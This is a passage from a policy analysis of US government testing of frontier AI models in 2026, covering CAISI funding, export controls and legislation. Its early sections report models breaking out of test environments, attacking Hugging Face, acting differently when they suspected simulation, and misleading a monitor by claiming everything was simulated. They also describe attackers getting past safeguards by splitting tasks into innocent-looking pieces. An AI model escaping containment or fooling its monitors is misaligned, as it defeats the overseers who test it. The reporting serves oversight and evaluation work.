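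A high score does not reliably identify which models need containment. Anthropic's models got into real systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, so a model that scores well below the NSA's threshold might do the same if it had the opportunity and tried.

The obvious remedy is to add tests of behaviour, but their results vary greatly from one scenario to another. After the incidents, Anthropic built several simulations and recorded how often each model took harmful or unauthorised action:

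| Simulated scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise whose only solution is out of bounds | About 80% | About 30% | About 30% |
| Coding task that tempts the model to leave its test environment | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified version of the Hugging Face attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If Anthropic had run only the third test, Mythos 5 would have looked safe. That test could detect the behaviour, because a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected they were in a simulation. In the first scenario, the two newer models took harmful action only after saying they thought the environment was fake.

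A model can also behave very differently in a test than in a product. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This gives government testers another reason to examine both the unrestricted model and the released product.

### Containing the next test

To measure a model's abilities well, testers remove safeguards, set very hard tasks and allow long runs with large computing budgets. Much the same conditions led to these incidents. OpenAI found that some agents tried riskier strategies as they put more effort into a problem. CAISI often tests models with reduced safeguards, so it faces the same hazard, as would the NSA if it tested models this way.

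The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of them. With support from the NCSC, it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Its staff now have to justify internet access for each test and check that the model can solve the task by the intended route.

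OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic has added monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also set requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

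A model's reasoning can mislead the AI system that monitors it. During the incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model kept stating that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor the instructions, actions and results without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Testers would benefit from running reviews both with and without the model's reasoning.

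Irregular has promised a white paper on the incidents, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. OpenAI expects the paper to cover containment and how to run cyber tests securely.

Less is public about American practice. The security measures reported for the early-access framework are aimed mainly at theft and misuse by insiders, although a facility with no outside connection would also help contain an agent. The government would need its own copy of the model to cut the connection completely, because a model on its developer's servers has to exchange data with the test machines. Officials may have other, unpublished rules. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures.

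### Misuse of released models

Criminals and foreign governments have also used released models in attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The company had detected the campaign in September. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. The attackers succeeded in a few cases.

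A pre-release benchmark could have shown that such a campaign was possible, but only if officials had set the threshold low enough. No model available in September 2025 would have met a threshold that required fully solving The Last Ones, for example. The spies didn't need a model that could complete an attack alone, because they could step in when it got stuck. A model's average progress through an attack would have better indicated how much it could help them.

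Tests of Claude's abilities could not have shown whether its safeguards would stop the group. The attackers claimed to be doing legitimate security testing and split the work into tasks that looked innocent. CAISI and UK AISI had found a similar weakness in Anthropic's filters in 2025. Tests with safeguards on are therefore more relevant to this kind of misuse than tests of ability alone.

Attackers can also use AI in ways that a hacking benchmark may not cover. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which someone used several AI agents to test malicious software against different security products and find ways to avoid detection. A model could be very useful for this even if it were poor at breaking into networks.

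### Incidents that nobody discloses

The public knows about these incidents because someone looked for them and chose to publish the results. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed an incident. A developer that never searches its records will have nothing to report, and a classified test that went wrong might remain secret.

Even a published account may be incomplete. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their investigation largely excluded the earlier warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators reported that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

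The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace such behaviour to its causes in training. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate the company's four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

The number of known incidents is therefore a poor basis for comparing developers or models. Mythos 5 has the worst public record, but Anthropic and AISI have both examined its transcripts closely. A model with no reported incidents may behave better, or it may have had fewer chances to cause harm and fewer people checking whether it did.

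## How government access has worked in practice

The agencies that are supposed to contain these tests and pass strong models to defenders had a disorderly 2026. Between February and June, the Pentagon cut off a leading developer, the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, including one the NSA was using.

These episodes show that early access can fail, and they may help explain why, but they are too few and too entangled with politics to show how often it will fail.

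### CAISI's budget

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about 0.5% of the $1.85 billion that went to its parent agency, NIST, a figure members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) cited in a letter asking for full funding. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings CAISI's budget to about $15 million.

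The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that a minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do all its tasks under the AI Action Plan would cost at least $84 million. IFP assumed that each technical employee costs about $350,000, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

IFP budgets surprisingly little for computing, at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. That is about $5.7 million in the larger version and, if the same share applies, $1.8 million in the smaller one. Even $1.8 million would buy more than 20,000 full attempts at one of UK AISI's older cyber ranges, at $85 each.

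Qualified staff are hard to recruit. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in private companies. Building tests also takes a long time. UK AISI spent five months on its hardest cyber range, and two models solved it in the first results it published. IFP assumed that tests, once built, could run for many years without major updates, freeing staff for other work. That assumption looks too optimistic for hacking tests, so the real cost is probably higher than IFP's estimate.

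UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. These gaps are a better guide to what CAISI needs than a comparison by share of total government spending, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. IFP calculated that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share.

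The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, and budget slides from NIST (2026) list an increase of $17 million for AI. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

Developers could reasonably bear some of the cost, since they profit from the models. The simplest contribution would be free computing time, which gives a company little influence over the results. Paying salaries is more sensitive, because a centre that relied on developers' donations to pay its evaluators would have a reason not to upset them. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which industry and philanthropies could support parts of NIST, but it expects Congress to keep funding the core work. IFP also suggests, as a stopgap, that other agencies buy evaluations from CAISI. The NSA or the Treasury could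 then pay CAISI for some of the testing that the executive order assigns them, without hiring a second team.

More money would not give CAISI any authority. No statute sets out its duties, and as Transformer points out, nobody in the government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it.

The order does name CISA, but the Trump administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The White House has also proposed cutting another $700 million from CISA's budget, even though the order relies on the agency to get security tools to hospitals and community banks. The NSA, which the order also names, has kept most of its funding but lost senior leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge.

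### Two directors and a halt to public reports

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, ran CAISI for four days in April. The White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, resigned after three months. Axios first reported the resignation on 20 July, and the administration did not say why he left, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

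Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department in an August letter why the White House had "ousted" both Burns and Fall. He also wrote in the letter that Fall had resigned, and the public evidence supports a forced removal only in Burns's case.

Even one such removal can make testing worse. People often learn how to get the most out of strong models by working for one of the few companies that build them. If a past job at Anthropic disqualifies someone, CAISI has to recruit from a smaller group. CAISI still employs Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as head of AI safety.

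On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. Others in the administration thought the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI already did.

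Accounts differ on whether CAISI kept testing. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, as saying that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of June's events. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it had kept testing. The Journal's sources also expected internal testing to continue, so a complete stop seems unlikely, though Ball may have known of a shorter or narrower one.

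The pause on publishing was not complete either. CAISI has published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, since the Journal's report. Khanna complained that CAISI's recent reports no longer covered propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI keep testing and publish "to the extent possible". If the restriction mainly affects American models, outsiders are losing the results most relevant to early access.

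### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute that reportedly ended Burns's time at CAISI began over a contract in which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on restricting uses such as mass domestic surveillance and developing autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon cut off Anthropic and told its own contractors and partners to stop doing business with the company. *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026) reports that this "supply chain risk" designation effectively blacklists Anthropic from military business, and that Anthropic sued several federal agencies in early March.

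Some Pentagon officials argued that Anthropic's stance showed the military couldn't rely on the company when it mattered, which Anthropic denied. Others in the administration wanted to settle the dispute so they could use Anthropic's models.

Two sources told Axios that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, was already using Mythos Preview by April, and a third said the model was used more widely in the intelligence community. By then Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations and had named only 12. Most organisations other than the NSA were scanning their own systems for vulnerabilities, but it is not known what the NSA did with the model.

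One Pentagon agency was therefore using a model from a company that Pentagon contractors had to avoid. This complicates the choice of trusted partners, because some operators of critical infrastructure also work for the military. A telecommunications company with Pentagon contracts could be an ideal trusted partner and still decide that scanning its network with an Anthropic model was too risky for its business.

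### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the second week of June, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra guardrails. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the public lost access to both. Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives this account in the think tank's article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

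Export controls let the government require permission before certain goods or technologies go abroad, and they can also apply when a foreign national gets access to a technology inside the United States. A company that offers a model online can't easily check every user's nationality, which is probably why Americans lost access to the models too. The controls seem to have cut off some of Anthropic's staff, since thezvi writes that all of the company's employees regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks later.

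The government was using a power that predated the executive order and does not depend on the NSA's benchmark. The agencies still had seven weeks to finish the benchmark and the early-access framework.

Government testing appears to have played only a small part in the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people the president listened to, including David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

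Access to the models was restored in stages. On 26 June Anthropic announced that the government would let it restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick covered more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 took longer. According to thezvi, it needed approval from the NSA and the Pentagon, which was then fighting Anthropic in court. NDTV reports that Lutnick lifted the ban after nearly three weeks and said Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns.

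His explanation suggests that Anthropic changed something. The suspension may have prevented some attacks if Anthropic strengthened the models' safeguards, but if Anthropic mainly gave officials more information, the suspension delayed the models without making them safer.

The interruption clearly hurt defenders. An organisation that had a list of suspected flaws from Mythos 5 on 12 June would have had to confirm them by hand or with a weaker model. Even the institutions on Lutnick's list lost two weeks, nearly half of the longest window the executive order allows the government.

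Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). The report came out the same week that a senior NSA official signed the Five Eyes warning about AI and cyber attacks.

An agency can partly protect itself by keeping a second developer's model ready. A separate national security directive from June tells defence and intelligence agencies to diversify their suppliers, according to Executive Gov's *Tim Kosiba*. Having several suppliers would help if one company fell out with the government, but would help less if officials restricted every strong model at once.

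### GPT-5.6 and the approval of customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. Instead it started with a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

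The wider release therefore waited at least 12 days, which is a short time for patching. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fix exploited flaws in 2025. At that pace, about 82% of them would still have been exposed after 12 days, even if a patch had been ready on the first day. The delay was more useful to officials who wanted to examine the model and to partners who could put temporary protections in place.

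In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, the companies' partner programmes, now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

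OpenAI said only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials saw the list but had no veto. The letters that the Office of the National Cyber Director later withheld are better evidence that the government approved partners, because the office's index describes them as telling companies which partners could have access. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before both OpenAI's limited preview and the partial return of Mythos 5, so it may well concern one of them.

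### The NSA's interest in "all the models"

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an event in Maryland on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He was describing both talks with developers about the voluntary testing scheme and an effort to buy and use powerful AI faster. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that Kosiba did not name the companies taking part in the scheme. He also did not confirm that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model under it, or say whether it was fully running.

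Testers need a model for only a few weeks, while an intelligence agency that uses one in its operations needs lasting access. If the NSA negotiates for both kinds of access at once, a developer may worry that an unrestricted copy it provides for a month of testing will end up in the agency's operations.

Testing every model would also stretch the NSA's staff. If five developers each submitted a new model every two months and allowed the full 30 days, the NSA would have 30 testing windows a year, with two or three open at any time. Testers would do better to give weak models a quick check and save their time for those near or above the threshold.

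### What is known about each model's tests

Public accounts of tests on individual models omit important details, such as how many days the testers had and whether they could fine-tune the model. The table sets out what is known about six cases from 2026. It includes tests by UK AISI because so little American testing is public.

| Model | Government testers | Access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
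| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | UK AISI; the NSA and CAISI also had the model | Restricted release to about 40 organisations | Anthropic kept the model from the public by its own choice; the executive order came within two months |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | UK AISI and, it seems, CAISI | US intelligence agencies had early access | UK AISI found several vulnerabilities; the Commerce Department suspended both models |
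| GPT-5.6 (June) | UK AISI | OpenAI also previewed the model's abilities to the US government | UK AISI found several vulnerabilities; OpenAI limited the first release at the government's request |
| Kimi K3 (July) | CAISI and UK AISI | After release only, on the developer's service | The two agencies published a joint assessment |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | UK AISI | Before public release, with cyber classifiers off | UK AISI reported supply-chain attacks in simulation; OpenAI gave the model its own "Critical" rating |
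| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | None by UK AISI before release | UK AISI had no chance to test it in advance | Anthropic released it without a British test |

Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none, in the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI may have found flaws and reported them privately or in a classified setting. But OpenAI publicly credited CAISI in 2025 for finding the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, so a general reluctance to name the centre is an unlikely explanation. CAISI's smaller staff is a more plausible one, and the removal of Burns in April may have made matters worse.

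The US government's largest known effects on these releases were the suspension of Anthropic's models and the delay to GPT-5.6. No published test result explains either. Officials may have relied on classified tests, but Transformer's reporting on the suspension suggests that testers' findings were a minor factor. UK AISI, which has no power to hold back a model, seems to have done more than the US government to alert developers to vulnerabilities they could fix.

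### Whether the voluntary system amounts to a licence

The executive order rules out using its early-access section to create a licensing system, meaning one that forbids an activity until an official permits it. Conner argues that the administration has created one anyway.

Conner argues that the export controls showed every developer what the government could do to an uncooperative company. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 and then waited for permission to release it widely. Officials were also deciding who could have new models first, and in August they finished a framework that the public cannot read. Conner writes that together these steps let the president set the standards for a new model, choose its first users and decide when everyone else can have it, though he does not claim that any single step amounts to a licence. In a later article, *The Many Open Questions*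 (Lawfare, 13 October), Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

Conner wrote both pieces, so they count as one opinion. According to thezvi's summary, Ball, who once worked for this administration, also described the events of June as improvised and involuntary approval of releases. The two disagree on what should happen next. Conner would let the government restrict a dangerous model temporarily, under rules set by Congress. Ball thinks that keeping the best models from the public is harmful, and that developers should release them widely with cautious safeguards and adjust the safeguards as they learn.

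The administration also has a reasonable case. The government would have export controls even without the order, because they come from other laws. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, and the administration cleared the broad launch within two weeks. Both episodes happened before the agencies had finished the framework, so they are weak evidence of how it operates. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

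For a few weeks in June and July, Anthropic and OpenAI faced what could fairly be called a licensing requirement, whatever the law called it. Anthropic could not offer its models without the government's consent, and OpenAI had good reason to think that ignoring a request would harm it. It is less clear whether this is still true. The best evidence that it is not would be a developer turning down a request for early access, releasing its model anyway and suffering no consequences.

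Companies may be worse off in one respect than under a formal licence. A builder who is refused a permit can usually see which rule was the problem and appeal, whereas a developer under the current system has seen the rules only once, in a meeting, and has no published deadline or right of appeal. This also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner describes a hypothetical president who, before an election, approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee.

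Thezvi dislikes this arrangement but still wants defenders to get strong models first. The developers had begun such staged releases on their own. The main disagreement is over who chooses the first recipients and whether anyone can check that choice.

Pressure may give the government access to more models, and sooner, which could help it find vulnerabilities. But a company that expects a suspension if its model looks too dangerous has less reason to volunteer alarming results, and the order does not legally require it to share them.

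### The accord of 29 September

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

The accord mostly complements early access rather than extending it. An auditor who stays with a company could notice problems that a one-month test of a finished model would miss, such as the warnings OpenAI overlooked before the attack on Hugging Face. The accord could also reduce CAISI's workload. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes an auditor's conclusions is largely free to ignore them.

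On 4 October Trump launched a "Super Intelligence Force" that reports directly to the White House and is to oversee domestic AI policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk pledges SpaceXSI rebrand after Trump's executive order*. Critics quoted in TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* said the new body "isn't the answer". The NSA, the Treasury, CISA, the Commerce Department and the National Cyber Director already have a say in this field. With the president's backing, the new body could settle disputes among them faster, but it could also move decisions about models further from the people who test them.

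### Proposals in Congress

The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a modest proposal, had advanced furthest by the summer. It would establish CAISI, a centre for evaluating AI, by statute, so that a future administration could not simply abolish it. The committee approved the bill unanimously in June, with $20 million a year for the centre. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount and said it was too early to know the right figure, while Transformer's sources attributed the withdrawal to a House rule that limits such increases. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported the amendment.

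Support for a stronger CAISI extends beyond Congress. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, also asks Congress to put the centre's role into law and increase its funding.

The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with secret work. The Defense Department has been in a dispute with Anthropic, so moving CAISI there is unlikely to make it look more neutral.

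A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license independent organisations to audit developers. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Unlike the accord, the draft would at least let the government refuse a licence to an auditor that was too close to its clients. Obernolte wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, but most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws. Transformer says their opposition has all but ended its chances in the current Congress.

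Other bills deal with incidents and emergencies. Representative Nate Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would apply to models above a capability threshold, according to thezvi. Conner mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address risks from the strongest models. If a law lets the president restrict a model, he wants it to require public disclosure and give the developer access to the courts, with a possible override by Congress. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but it would have had to give its reasons, and Anthropic could have challenged them in court.

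None of these proposals would fully protect testers from political pressure. In June the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that presidents can remove the leaders of most independent agencies at will. Ben Rossen, a lawyer quoted by thezvi, says this means Congress could not protect the heads of a new AI regulator that had binding powers from being removed. A law could preserve CAISI and guarantee its budget, but it probably could not stop a president from removing another director after four days.
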